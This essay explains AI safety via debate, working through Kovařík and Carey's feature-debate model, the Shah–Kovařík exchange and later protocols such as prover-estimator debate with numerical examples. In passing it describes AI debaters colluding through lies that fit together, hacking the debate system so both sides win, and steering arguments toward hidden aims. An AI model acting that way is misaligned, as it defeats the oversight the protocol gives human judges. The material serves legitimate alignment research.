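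In a feature debate, both debaters may choose the same end of the optimal interval, so the largest error under best play in world w is the larger of |L − f(w)| and |M − f(w)|. It is zero only if L, M and the truth coincide. If L and M differ and the truth lies between them, the debaters may happen to give the true value, but the score gives them no incentive to. In the second car, the error can reach 0.2 if the true value is 0.5, and 0.7 if it is 1.

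Suppose a buyer asks whether at least two of three parts are sound, and the debaters can reveal only the three inspection results. The judge sees two of these results, and each of the three possible pairs produces an estimate. Any two pairs share one result. If the debater who wants a high estimate goes first, they can reveal the result shared by the two pairs with the highest estimates, and the opponent then picks the lower of those two. If the other debater goes first, they can do the reverse. Best play ends on the middle estimate in either order.

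| The car | Probability | Estimate after best play | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three parts sound, or all three bad | 0.25 | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| sound brakes, and either the engine or the gearbox sound | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| any other combination | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The debate's worst-case error is 0.5, and its average error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.255. The debate helps, because a buyer who sees no results and stays at 0.65 would be wrong by 0.455 on average. But a buyer who sees two results picked at random would be wrong by only 0.22 on average. So although debate clearly beat random evidence in the pixel game, perfect play doesn't guarantee that it will.

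More recent work makes the same distinction between the worst case and the average. Li and colleagues say that earlier protocols aimed for honesty on all but a small fraction of questions, while theirs guarantees that honesty is the best policy on every question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument relies on a limit on the share of mistakes, so it covers only uses where a small number of mistakes can do little damage.

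Buhl and colleagues also require that both debaters be honest at equilibrium, meaning that no dishonest answer earns a higher reward. Feature debate can meet this condition without being truth-promoting. When the truth lies inside a wide optimal interval, a wrong answer in the interval earns the same reward as the true one, so no dishonest answer earns more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* avoids this problem by requiring that every equilibrium lead to correct answers on almost all questions.

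### Speaking order as a warning sign

A user who doesn't know the truth can't measure the debate error directly, but can swap the speaking order and compare the two results, L and M. At least one of them must be (M − L)/2 or more from the truth, so the worst-case error is at least that large. It is exactly that large when the truth is halfway between them.

The payoffs can reveal such a gap. If both answers lie in the optimal interval, the second speaker receives |a₁ − a₂|. If the answers are 0.4 and 0.6 and whoever speaks second gains 0.2, the interval must be at least 0.2 long and the worst-case error at least 0.1. The true values can be larger. In the second car, the same answers would produce the same payoffs, although the interval is 0.4 long and the worst-case error is at least 0.2. If the answers are identical, the payoffs are zero under both orders, whatever the interval's length.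 A better test is to assign the answers 0 and 1, so that each debater moves the judge's estimate as far as possible toward its own answer, and then compare the estimates under the two orders.

In this model, an order effect can only favour the second speaker. Real judges may instead favour the first because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust later judgments towards the first information received. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) describe anchoring in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and note that in legal cases an early hypothesis may dominate even when later evidence should change the assessment. An order effect in either direction is a sign of error. If a judge ends at 0.3 under one order and at 0.7 under the other, at least one of these beliefs is off by 0.2 or more, whether the cause lies in the evidence or in the judge's psychology.

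A large order effect proves that there is a problem, but a problem can also exist without one. The order makes no difference for any of the eight possible cars in the table above, but the error still reaches 0.5. The error can reach 1 when the answer is yes only if every one of many features is present. For some questions about whether a count is odd or even, the optimal interval runs from 0 to 1.

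### Why the payoffs must add up to zero

The payoffs add up to zero, so any change in the judge's belief that raises one debater's payoff lowers the other's by the same amount. Debaters with different answers therefore cannot both gain by agreeing to keep quiet.

A designer could instead score each debater on how close their answer is to the judge's final estimate, regardless of how well the opponent does. In the car with sound brakes, a sound engine and a worn gearbox, Alice and Bob could then both answer 0.5 and reveal the brakes and the gearbox. The buyer would believe 0.5, and both debaters would get the highest possible score even though the debate error would be 0.5. Under the zero-sum score, this agreement would not hold, because Alice could gain 0.3 by answering 0.8 instead, which would reduce the error to 0.2.

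Changes that sound reasonable can create the same problem. Kovařík and Carey warn against rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good, or penalising both when a debate is inconclusive, because either rule gives the debaters a reason not to criticise each other's answers. Suppose Alice knows of a flaw in Bob's answer that is hard to explain. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If she points out the flaw, she has a 45% chance of winning, a 35% chance of losing, and a 20% chance of leaving the judge confused. If a confused judge means a draw, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.1, so she will do it. If a confused judge means that both lose, it is worth 0.45 − 0.35 − 0.2 = −0.1, so she will keep quiet.

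Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. But nobody can define honesty in advance in a way a score could use, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together. They also point out that the rules alone can't keep the game zero-sum, because a sufficiently capable debater might hack the system that runs the debate so that both sides win forever.

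Even an intact zero-sum score prevents agreement only on answers outside the optimal interval. If both debaters answer 0.9 in the second car, either can gain 0.2 by switching to 0.7. But if both answer 0.7 and the truth is 0.3, neither can gain by switching. Once they have given the same answer, both score zero no matter what they reveal, so neither has a reason to show the judge anything useful.

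The score has this weakness because it contains only the two answers and the judge's estimate, not the truth, f(w). The derivation of the optimal interval doesn't use f(w) either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add that a debater may also have aims outside the score. It can pursue them by choosing which winning argument to make, even when it wins with a correct verdict.

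Any mistake in the judge's starting beliefs therefore carries over into the debaters' answers. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who updates correctly from a wrong prior. Suppose the buyer thinks that only 20% of such cars have sound brakes, when 80% do. For the same car, with sound brakes, a sound engine and a worn gearbox, the three possible pairs of results now lead to estimates of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Both debaters should give the middle estimate, which is now 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the debate error grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

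## Questions that defeat a short debate

A feature debate that is too short can end far from the truth, even with perfect debaters and a judge who starts from the correct prior. Kovařík and Carey prove that an N-round debate is truth-promoting for every question whose answer depends on at most N features. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone in such a debate, so it ends at the true value when both sides play optimally, whoever starts.

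One more relevant feature removes this guarantee. Suppose that eight features matter and each debater has seven turns. The judge has time for 14 features, but a debater who doesn't want the judge to see all eight can use every turn on something irrelevant, and the opponent can show only seven. The length of a debate therefore has to be measured by what one debater can show while the other wastes half of the judge's attention.

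Kovařík and Carey show that with N + 1 relevant features, the debate error can be 1 in the worst world, and that for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds. Their example of an error of 1 asks whether N + 1 features, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, are all exactly 1. If they are, the true answer is 1, but the judge gives a hidden feature no chance of being exactly 1, so the estimate stays at 0 until the last feature appears. Features decided by fair coins would give an error of only 1/2, because one hidden coin leaves the estimate at 1/2, though Kovařík and Carey say the result would be the same. With yes-or-no features, the error gets close to 1 only if each "yes" is improbable.

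### Are all ten facts true?

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether ten facts are all true, with seven turns each. Alice argues that they are, and Bob argues that they aren't. Each fact was as likely to be true as false, and all ten happen to be true.

The judge's estimate starts at 1/1024 and doubles with every true fact that Alice reveals. After seven facts, it is 128/1024, or 1/8. Bob reveals only irrelevant things, since any of the ten facts would help Alice. The result is 1/8 whoever starts, so 1/8 is the only optimal answer and the debate error is 7/8. Two more rounds would raise the estimate to 1/2, and the tenth fact would raise it to 1. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. A strategic judge would do better by noticing that Bob had seven chances to show a false fact and never did.

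If any of the ten facts is false, Bob shows a false one and the estimate drops to 0, which is correct. The estimate is wrong only when all ten are true, which has a probability of 1/1024. The error is then 7/8, so the average error is 7/8 × 1/1024, or about 0.0009.

Even a user who skipped the debate and always answered no would have an average error of only about 0.0010, because the question was nearly settled before anyone spoke. People tend to ask whether everything on a list is in order when there is a fair chance that it is. The table shows the results of the same seven-round debate when the ten facts are more or less likely to be true.

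| Chance that each fact is true | Chance that all ten are true | Final estimate if all ten are true | Average debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.0009 |
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.512 | 0.052 |
| 95% | 0.599 | 0.857 | 0.085 |
| 99% | 0.904 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

The debate does worst in worlds that almost never occur. Its average error peaks just below 0.1, when each fact is true about 92% of the time, and the worst error at that point is about 0.23. This is a fairly mild failure for someone who runs many debates and can tolerate a few mistakes. The average is less reassuring if the questions don't come from the prior. A user who only debates cases that already look perfect will encounter the worlds where the debate does worst far more often than the table indicates.

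### Odd or even

Another question is whether the number of true facts among the ten is odd, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. If each fact is independently true with probability 1/2, a single hidden fact is as likely to change the answer as not. The judge's probability that the number is odd therefore stays at 1/2 through the first nine facts, and the judge learns the answer only from the tenth.

In a seven-round debate, neither debater can reveal all ten facts alone, and whichever side is wrong has no reason to help. Both debaters should answer 1/2. Since the true answer is always 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 in every world, so the average error equals the worst-case error.

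As with the three-part car, swapping the speaking order does not reveal the failure in either example. The estimate under both orders is 1/8 when all ten facts are true and 1/2 for the odd-or-even question.

The picture changes if the judge expects each fact to be false. Suppose each is true only 1% of the time. With m facts still hidden, the probability that an odd number of them are true is

(1 − 0.98^m) / 2

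Suppose again that all ten are true. The judge's estimate starts at 0.09, then moves to 0.92, 0.07, 0.93, 0.06 and 0.95 as successive facts are revealed. The judge is always more than 90% sure and changes sides with every fact. The last speaker can flip the verdict by revealing another true fact or preserve it by saying something irrelevant. The optimal interval runs from below 0.1 to above 0.9, and this time swapping the order does expose the problem. Kovařík and Carey compare this to real debates in which each new argument surprises the judge, who ends up siding with the most recent speaker.

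Under this prior, the probability that all ten facts are true is 1 in 10²⁰. The most likely world, with a probability of 90%, has no true facts. In that world, the debater arguing for "even" reveals seven false facts, and the judge's estimate ends at 0.03, close to the correct value of 0.

### An objection that needs its own answer

A debater can also stall by raising a problem that has a solution but takes time to answer. Kovařík and Carey give an example with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. A used car can illustrate it. A buyer asks whether the car is safe. It is safe if its brakes are sound, unless the manufacturer recalled a steering part and nobody replaced it. Half of cars have sound brakes. One car in a thousand has the recalled part, and, independently, one owner in a thousand has replaced that part. This car has sound brakes, a recalled part and an owner who replaced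 it, so it is safe.

If Alice opens a one-round debate by showing that the brakes are sound, the buyer's estimate rises to 0.999, but Bob then reveals the recall and it falls to 0.001. She does better to open with the replacement, which makes the recall harmless, but then the buyer never learns about the brakes and the estimate stays at 1/2. If Bob starts, he reveals the recall, Alice has to answer with the replacement, and the estimate again ends at 1/2. With two rounds, she can show both the brakes and the replacement, and the estimate reaches 1 whatever Bob does. One round would be enough if recalls didn't exist.

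Some objections take longer to answer than to raise. Suppose the recall is harmless only if three separate one-in-a-thousand facts all hold, and in this car they do. Bob needs only one turn to raise the recall. In a two-round debate, Alice can at best show two of the three facts, which leaves the judge's estimate at 0.0005. A third round brings it back to 1/2, and a fourth raises it to 1.

The buyer is being reasonable, because under this prior a recalled part almost always makes the car unsafe. The combination in the original example occurs in one car in two million, and Bob benefits when the buyer applies what is true of most recalled cars to this exception.

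### Debaters who can challenge each other

In all three examples, the debaters can only show single facts, but the 2018 proposal lets them make broader claims and challenge each other's. Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised this objection in a discussion with Kovařík on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. He argued that debaters who can challenge claims would solve these examples easily.

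Suppose Bob says that not all ten facts are true. Alice can ask him which one is false, show the judge that fact, and win. Shah allowed that naming the false fact might count as a harder question than the original, and gave a version that avoids this. Alice asks Bob whether the false fact is among the first five or the last five, then keeps halving the group he picks. After at most four challenges, one fact is left for the judge to check. Seven challenges are enough for 128 facts, because each one halves the list (2⁷ = 128). A long enough list defeats this method too, but Shah thought it reasonable for a debate to have some such limit.

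The same *binary search* can settle whether the number of true facts is odd or even. Suppose Alice says it is even and Bob says it is odd. Each then has to say whether the number of true facts in each half of the list is odd or even. If they agreed about both halves, they would agree about the total, so they must disagree about at least one. They repeat the process on that half until they disagree about a single fact. For a million facts this takes 20 halvings, whereas a feature debate would need a million rounds.

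In the car example, Alice can ask Bob whether he disputes the brakes or the replacement. The brakes are sound, so he has to dispute the replacement, which she then shows to the judge. The judge doesn't need to check the brakes because Bob has conceded that they are sound. A long series of stalling objections fails in the same way, because Bob has to say which one he stands by.

Some questions don't split into parts like this, and for them the judge would still stay at 1/2. Shah didn't mind, because such a debate hasn't misled anybody. He wanted to know how much the debate improves the judge's belief, whereas Kovařík was thinking of a user who starts with a belief too weak to act on, comes out of the debate fully convinced, and acts. Kovařík accepted that the better standard depends on the application. The two standards give very different results for the ten fair coins that all came up true.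 The debate raised the judge's probability for the correct answer from 1/1024 to 1/8, but by Kovařík and Carey's measure it nearly fails completely, with an error of 7/8.

### Counting primes

Shah also made the more general point that a judge who updates only on revealed facts gives up most of the power of the original proposal. Irving and colleagues had described that power using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time, so it includes questions that may take exponentially many steps to solve.

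Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (P). If one AI system may propose a solution for this judge to check, the pair can handle NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to verify. When two systems, Alice and Bob, debate, Alice wins if there is a statement x she can make such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard theorem, every question in PSPACE can be written as an alternating chain of these, whose length is polynomial in the length of the question. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices, so with perfect play a judge limited to P gets correct answers to any question in PSPACE.

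One example is counting the primes up to a large number. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. The process then repeats within that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
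|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at every step, tests whether 15 is prime, and rules against her. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, however she chooses the split. If her total is right, she can give correct counts at every step, and Bob has no error to attack.

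For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers, and the debate takes 100 splits. The fastest known method for counting primes that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10¹⁵ steps. If the debaters could only reveal whether individual numbers are prime, as in a feature debate, even a million rounds would leave nearly the whole range unseen. The judge in the challenge game also sees very little of the range, but Alice's claims cover all of it, and Bob's choice of where to look is informative.

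According to Shah, a judge with limited time who works only from the revealed facts can do only a polynomial amount of computation, so debate can solve only problems in P rather than all of PSPACE. A debate with challenges can instead represent a tree of arguments and counterarguments exponentially larger than anything the judge reads.

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, for example, Bob has to know how many primes there are in every disputed range. The researchers call their complexity results analogies and don't expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE.

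### Kovařík's reply

Kovařík agreed that the three examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other. He and Carey had already written that high-level claims seem critical to debate's success. They suggested modelling these claims with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by probabilistic links, where each claim would give the value of one variable. Shah doubted that this would be enough, because the judge would apparently still update only on the evidence presented.

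Kovařík meant the examples as simple illustrations of general problems, which he expected to come back in other forms. He thought that for any judge and any rules, there is a limit to how far a debater can take the judge beyond what the judge already understands. A claim that needs a longer explanation than this limit allows will lose even if it is true. He couldn't say what such a claim would look like without a specific set of rules to examine. It might help to let debaters argue that a question is too hard to explain in the time available, but then a debater with a bad case could say so every time.

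He also pointed out that unstable debates needn't be rare, because a judge with a wrong prior can be constantly surprised even in ordinary worlds. With the correct prior, this happens only in unlikely worlds. If the judge thinks each of the ten facts has a 1% chance of being true when nearly all of them usually are, the swings between 0.09 and 0.92 become typical. Similarly, Bob's objection will regularly mislead a buyer who thinks that owners almost never replace recalled parts when most of them do.

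Shah answered that any method of aligning AI has to assume that the information people provide is correct to some extent. That is fair, but debaters choose what to reveal according to its effect on the judge, so they will look for the points on which the judge's prior is most wrong.

### When the opponent can't find the error

The binary search requires Bob to know which half contains the false claim, so it runs into the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with primality testing. Suppose Alice says that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides its possible divisors into ranges and claims that no range contains a divisor. A quick test can tell Bob that the number isn't prime, but finding which range contains a divisor is close to factoring the number, which may be far beyond him. Shah made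 this kind of difficulty the headline of a newsletter issue, *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021).

Since 2024, several researchers have designed rules for debaters with limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the 2018 result relied on an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. In the simplest version of their alternative, Alice states what a computation looks like at its midpoint, Bob chooses which half to examine, and they repeat this until they reach a single step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only as T × log T. The judge makes a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is. The honest debater wins much more often than not, even against a liar with unlimited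 computing power.

Holland and colleagues study a variant with cross-examination. Alice states the probability of each next bit in the computation, and Bob can stop her at any claim he disputes. The judge then rules on that claim alone. If Bob never stops her, Alice wins. These protocols cover computations that the honest debater could carry out directly, but they don't solve the hidden divisor problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues left for future work.

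In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true instead of having to pick out the false one. If she hides one error among many claims, his estimates will be only slightly off, which is good enough when slight errors in the individual claims can't overturn the conclusion.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little the judge needs to read, again assuming unlimited debaters. It represents a question as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and then three bits: the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total, or 23 bits for a million gates.

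On the odd-or-even question, the judge can't do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different places. Any of the n facts can change the answer, so the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits.

The question about ten true facts returns in the 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, who use a number called *fractional block sensitivity* to measure how easily errors can overturn an argument. In their model, if Bob can't tell which claim is false, he picks one at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the sensitivity is ρ, he picks a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ. In the earlier example where Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is just under 4. For "all ten facts are true", ρ is 10, because an error in any one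 of the ten facts is enough to change the answer.

Their rule against brittle arguments limits ρ. If the limit were 4, Alice couldn't present all ten facts in one step even if all ten were true. She could group them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which keeps ρ at 2 in each step. But Bob would have to choose correctly in four steps in a row, and his guaranteed chance of exposing a lie would fall to 1/16. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if individual verdicts are its only source of information about human judgment. Bob can therefore expose one false fact among a million with 20 challenges if he knows which one it is, but he needs on the order of a million checks if he doesn't.

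## Questions on which a short debate comes close to the truth

A short debate can fail badly when the meaning of one fact depends on others that the judge hasn't seen, as in the odd-or-even question. Kovařík and Carey also analyse two kinds of question on which this is less of a problem. With independent pros and cons, each fact moves the judge by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. With facts revealed one digit at a time, the facts may interact, but the limit on how much each can matter halves from one fact to the next.

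### Adding up pros and cons

In a letter of 1772, Benjamin Franklin explained how he made difficult decisions. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, one for reasons in favour and one for reasons against. He filled them in over three or four days, because the reasons never all came to mind at once. Then he crossed out reasons that balanced, so if one reason in favour seemed to weigh as much as two against, he struck out all three. He admitted that reasons cannot be weighed with the precision of algebra.

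Probability theory can supply the precision. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. For odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(fact given yes) / P(fact given no)

Taking logarithms turns this into an addition. The logarithm of the odds is the *log-odds*, and the logarithm of the fraction on the right is the strength of the fact, or its weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". With natural logarithms, log-odds of −1 correspond to a probability of 0.27, 0 to 0.5, 1 to 0.73, and 2 to 0.88.

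Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls how British codebreakers added up evidence like this on sheets printed in Banbury. Alan Turing named the unit for a tenfold change in the odds the *ban*, after the town. A tenth of a ban, the *deciban*, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses decibans to measure how much a language model's belief moves when it is given up to 16 pieces of evidence.

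The same addition to the log-odds changes the probability less as the probability nears 0 or 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of five independent facts that each double the odds. Starting from 50%, the probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, while each fact adds 0.69 to the log-odds.

A fact has a fixed strength only if the facts are independent given the answer. Among the worlds where the answer is yes, learning one fact must not change the judge's probabilities for the others, and the same must hold among the worlds where the answer is no. Good notes that weights of evidence add up even without independence if one weighs each fact given those before it, but then a fact's weight depends on when it comes up.

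The car with three parts fails this test, even though the conditions of its parts are independent. If the buyer first learns that the engine is sound, the odds that at least two parts are sound rise by a factor of 4.8. If the buyer already knows that the gearbox is worn, learning that the engine is sound raises those odds by a factor of 6. If the buyer already knows that the brakes are sound, learning that the engine is sound settles the question.

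### Why speaking order stops mattering

In Kovařík and Carey's version, the debate concerns something that nobody can look up, such as whether a car will run for another five years. The debaters know many independent facts that bear on it. The question is how likely the car is to last given all these facts, so the true answer is the probability that a judge with unlimited time would reach (say, 0.25). The debate error doesn't depend on whether the car actually lasts.

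Suppose Alice gives the higher answer and therefore pushes the estimate up. After N rounds,

final log-odds = starting log-odds + strengths of the revealed facts in favour − strengths of the revealed facts against

Alice does best to reveal the N strongest facts in favour, and Bob the N strongest facts against. A debater who runs out of helpful facts reveals something irrelevant. Neither plan depends on what the opponent does, because nothing one debater reveals can change how much the other's facts move the judge's estimate. Bob also can't gain by revealing Alice's facts before she does, since a fact in favour raises the estimate by the same amount whoever reveals it.

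The estimate is therefore the same whoever starts. The optimal interval shrinks to a single number, and both debaters should answer exactly that number.

Suppose a car has three facts in its favour, of strengths 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and four against it, of strengths 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The buyer starts at even odds, so all seven facts together give log-odds of 3.5 − 4.6 = −1.1, or a probability of 0.25.

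| Rounds | Total shown in favour | Total shown against | Log-odds | Estimate | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The buyer favors the wrong conclusion until the third round. In a one-round debate, an honest debater who answers 0.25 loses 0.37 to an opponent who answers 0.62, and swapping the speaking order does not reveal the problem.

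Bob has more evidence than Alice, but it is spread over more facts, and he can show only one per turn. In a short debate, a few strong arguments beat many weak ones. A buyer who saw two of the seven facts at random would end up 0.28 from the truth on average, closer than one round of perfect play would bring them.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose a single fact of strength 3.0 favours the car and fifty facts of strength 0.2 each count against it. The true answer is below 0.001. After five rounds, the buyer's estimate is 0.88, and it does not fall to 0.5 until the fifteenth.

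### The evidence left over

The size of the mistake depends on what the debaters didn't get to show:

true log-odds − final log-odds = evidence left in favour − evidence left against

In the example with seven facts, after one round the judge has not seen evidence worth 1.5 in favour and 3.1 against, so the final log-odds are too high by 1.6. The error depends only on the difference between these two amounts. If the hidden evidence is large but balanced, it cancels out, and the debate still ends at the truth.

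This also means that an extra round can make the judge's estimate less accurate. Suppose the facts in favour have strengths 1.0 and 0.9, and the facts against have strengths 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. From even odds, the true answer is 0.52. After one round, the estimate is 0.50. In the second round, Alice adds her other strong fact and Bob can add only one of his weak ones, which raises the estimate to 0.67.

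A given gap in log-odds causes a smaller error in probability when the estimate is close to 0 or 1. In the third round of the example with seven facts, a gap of 0.9 causes an error of 0.20, but the same gap between log-odds of 5.0 and 4.1 causes an error of 0.01. A short debate over independent evidence is therefore safest when one side is overwhelmingly stronger and has been able to show it.

### Stopping early

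If the debaters show their strongest facts first, the judge can tell from the facts shown how strong the hidden ones could be at most. Suppose Bob's latest fact has strength 0.2. None of his remaining facts can be stronger, so in r further rounds he can move the log-odds by at most 0.2 × r. Kovařík and Carey's stopping rule ends the debate as soon as the losing debater can no longer move the estimate past the midpoint between the two answers.

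The rule is useful only if the debaters have given different answers, so suppose the user assigns the answers 1 and 0. The midpoint is then 0.5, or log-odds of 0. In the debate about one strong fact and fifty weak ones, Alice leads by 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8 after the first round. If the debate has five rounds, Bob can make up at most 0.8 in the remaining four, so the judge can stop at once. If it has twenty rounds, he can make up 3.8, so the judge has to keep listening. Bob takes the lead in round 16. By then Alice has been revealing irrelevant facts for fifteen rounds, so the judge can stop.

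In the five-round debate, the judge who stops early correctly predicts who would have won but still reaches the wrong conclusion about the car. Stopping early saves the judge time but doesn't make the debate more accurate, unlike *sequential analysis*, in which one keeps collecting evidence until the total is strong enough to decide.

It is an extra assumption that debaters show their strongest facts first. In a debate of fixed length, the order doesn't affect their scores, because only the total counts. A judge could give them a reason to start with their strongest facts by announcing the stopping rule in advance. The debate might then end before a losing debater who opened with a weak fact could show a strong one.

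If the user also knows how many relevant facts there are, the judge can calculate an upper limit on the gap. No hidden fact is stronger than the stronger of the two debaters' latest facts. After three rounds of the example with seven facts, one fact is still hidden, and the latest facts have strengths 0.5 and 1.0. The true log-odds must lie within 1.0 of −0.2, so the true answer is between 0.23 and 0.69. After two rounds, three facts are hidden, each with a strength of at most 1.2, and the range is 0.04 to 0.98. The limit is informative only when the hidden facts are few or very weak.

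For a question with K relevant facts, Kovařík and Carey count K − 2N hidden facts after N rounds. This count is too low if a debater has run out of good facts and spent turns on irrelevant ones. After five rounds of the debate about fifty-one facts, Alice has spent four of her turns on irrelevant facts, so 45 facts are hidden rather than 41. The limit is then 45 × 0.2 = 9.0, which is exactly the gap between the buyer's log-odds of 2.0 and the true log-odds of −7.0. With 41 hidden facts, the limit would have been 8.2, which is smaller than that gap.

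### One digit at a time

In the digit-by-digit version, the facts no longer need to be independent, but each turn reveals less. Kovařík and Carey compare it to learning which city somebody lives in without learning the full address. Each feature is a number from 0 to 1 written in binary, and each turn reveals one digit. The debaters have to reveal a feature's digits in order. If the condition of an engine is 0.6, the first digit shows that it lies between 0.5 and 1, the second that it lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and every further digit halves the range again.

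The answer must not react too strongly to any one feature. Mathematicians call a function *Lipschitz continuous* if a small change in its inputs can cause at most a proportionally small change in its output. Here the condition is that for any two worlds w and v,

|f(w) − f(v)| ≤ L × (½ |w₁ − v₁| + ¼ |w₂ − v₂| + ⅛ |w₃ − v₃| + …)

L now stands for the *Lipschitz constant*, not the lower end of the optimal interval. The fractions add up to 1, so the answers in any two worlds differ by at most L. If L is 1, the first feature alone can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on. Within these limits, the features may combine in any way.

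Either debater can keep the judge close to the truth by revealing digits in the right order. Alice, for example, reveals one digit of feature 1, then one each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Completing n passes takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 turns. Four passes take ten turns and leave the following uncertainty if L is 1.

| Feature | Digits revealed | Range still possible | Weight | Range × weight |
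|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| all later ones | 0 | 1 | 1/16 in total | 2/32 |

The last column adds up to 6/32, or 0.19. In every world that is still possible, then, the answer is within 0.19 of the truth. The judge's estimate is an average over these worlds, so it is within 0.19 as well. For other values of n, the first n features contribute 1/2^(n+1) each and the later ones 2/2^(n+1) together, which gives

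debate error after n(n + 1)/2 rounds ≤ L(n + 2)/2^(n+1)

Bob can't prevent this by stalling, because Alice needs only her own turns. If he reveals a digit from her list, she moves on to the next one. A debater who follows the pattern can make sure that the estimate ends at most 0.19 below the truth when pushing it up, or at most 0.19 above when pushing it down. Best play does at least as well for each debater, so the whole optimal interval lies within 0.19 of the truth.

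Kovařík and Carey's theorem gives a tighter bound, 0.125 after ten rounds. But the last step of their proof assumes that (n + 2)/2^(n+1) is at most 1/2^n, which is false for every n ≥ 1. For short debates, the proof therefore supports only the bound above.

With L = 1, the bound is 0.5 after three rounds, 0.31 after six, 0.06 after 21 and below 0.01 after 55. Most of these rounds are used to spell out digits. If one turn revealed a whole feature, Alice could show the first ten features in ten rounds, and the error would be at most 1/1024.

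The derivation barely depends on the judge's prior. If the answers in all the remaining worlds are within 0.19 of the truth, their average is too, whatever weights the judge gives those worlds. So the bound also holds for a biased judge, as long as the judge's prior doesn't rule out the actual world. But when the facts are independent pros and cons, a buyer whose log-odds start 1.0 too high will still be 1.0 too high after hearing every fact.

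The condition guarantees little when L is large. If the question is whether an odd number of ten facts are true, changing the tenth fact changes the answer by 1, but that fact's weight is only 1/1024, so L must be at least 1024. The bound then doesn't fall below 1 until round 91, although ten rounds are enough to show all ten facts. Kovařík and Carey chose the halving weights for convenience. They care more about the general point that known limits on the weight of arguments imply limits on the debate error.

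### Which real questions are like this

Kovařík and Carey think that treating arguments as independent is often a reasonable approximation, for instance when someone chooses a car, and an especially good one for a survey whose respondents answered independently.

The survey fits the assumption well, but debate works badly on it. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents say yes and 40 say no, and each response moves the judge's log-odds by 0.5. A judge who sees all the responses moves from even odds to near certainty. In a debate, Alice shows a yes and Bob shows a no in every round, and the two cancel, so the judge's probability is still 0.5 after 40 rounds and 80 responses. A random sample of 20 would contain 12 yeses and 8 noes on average, and a sample with that split would bring the probability to 0.88.

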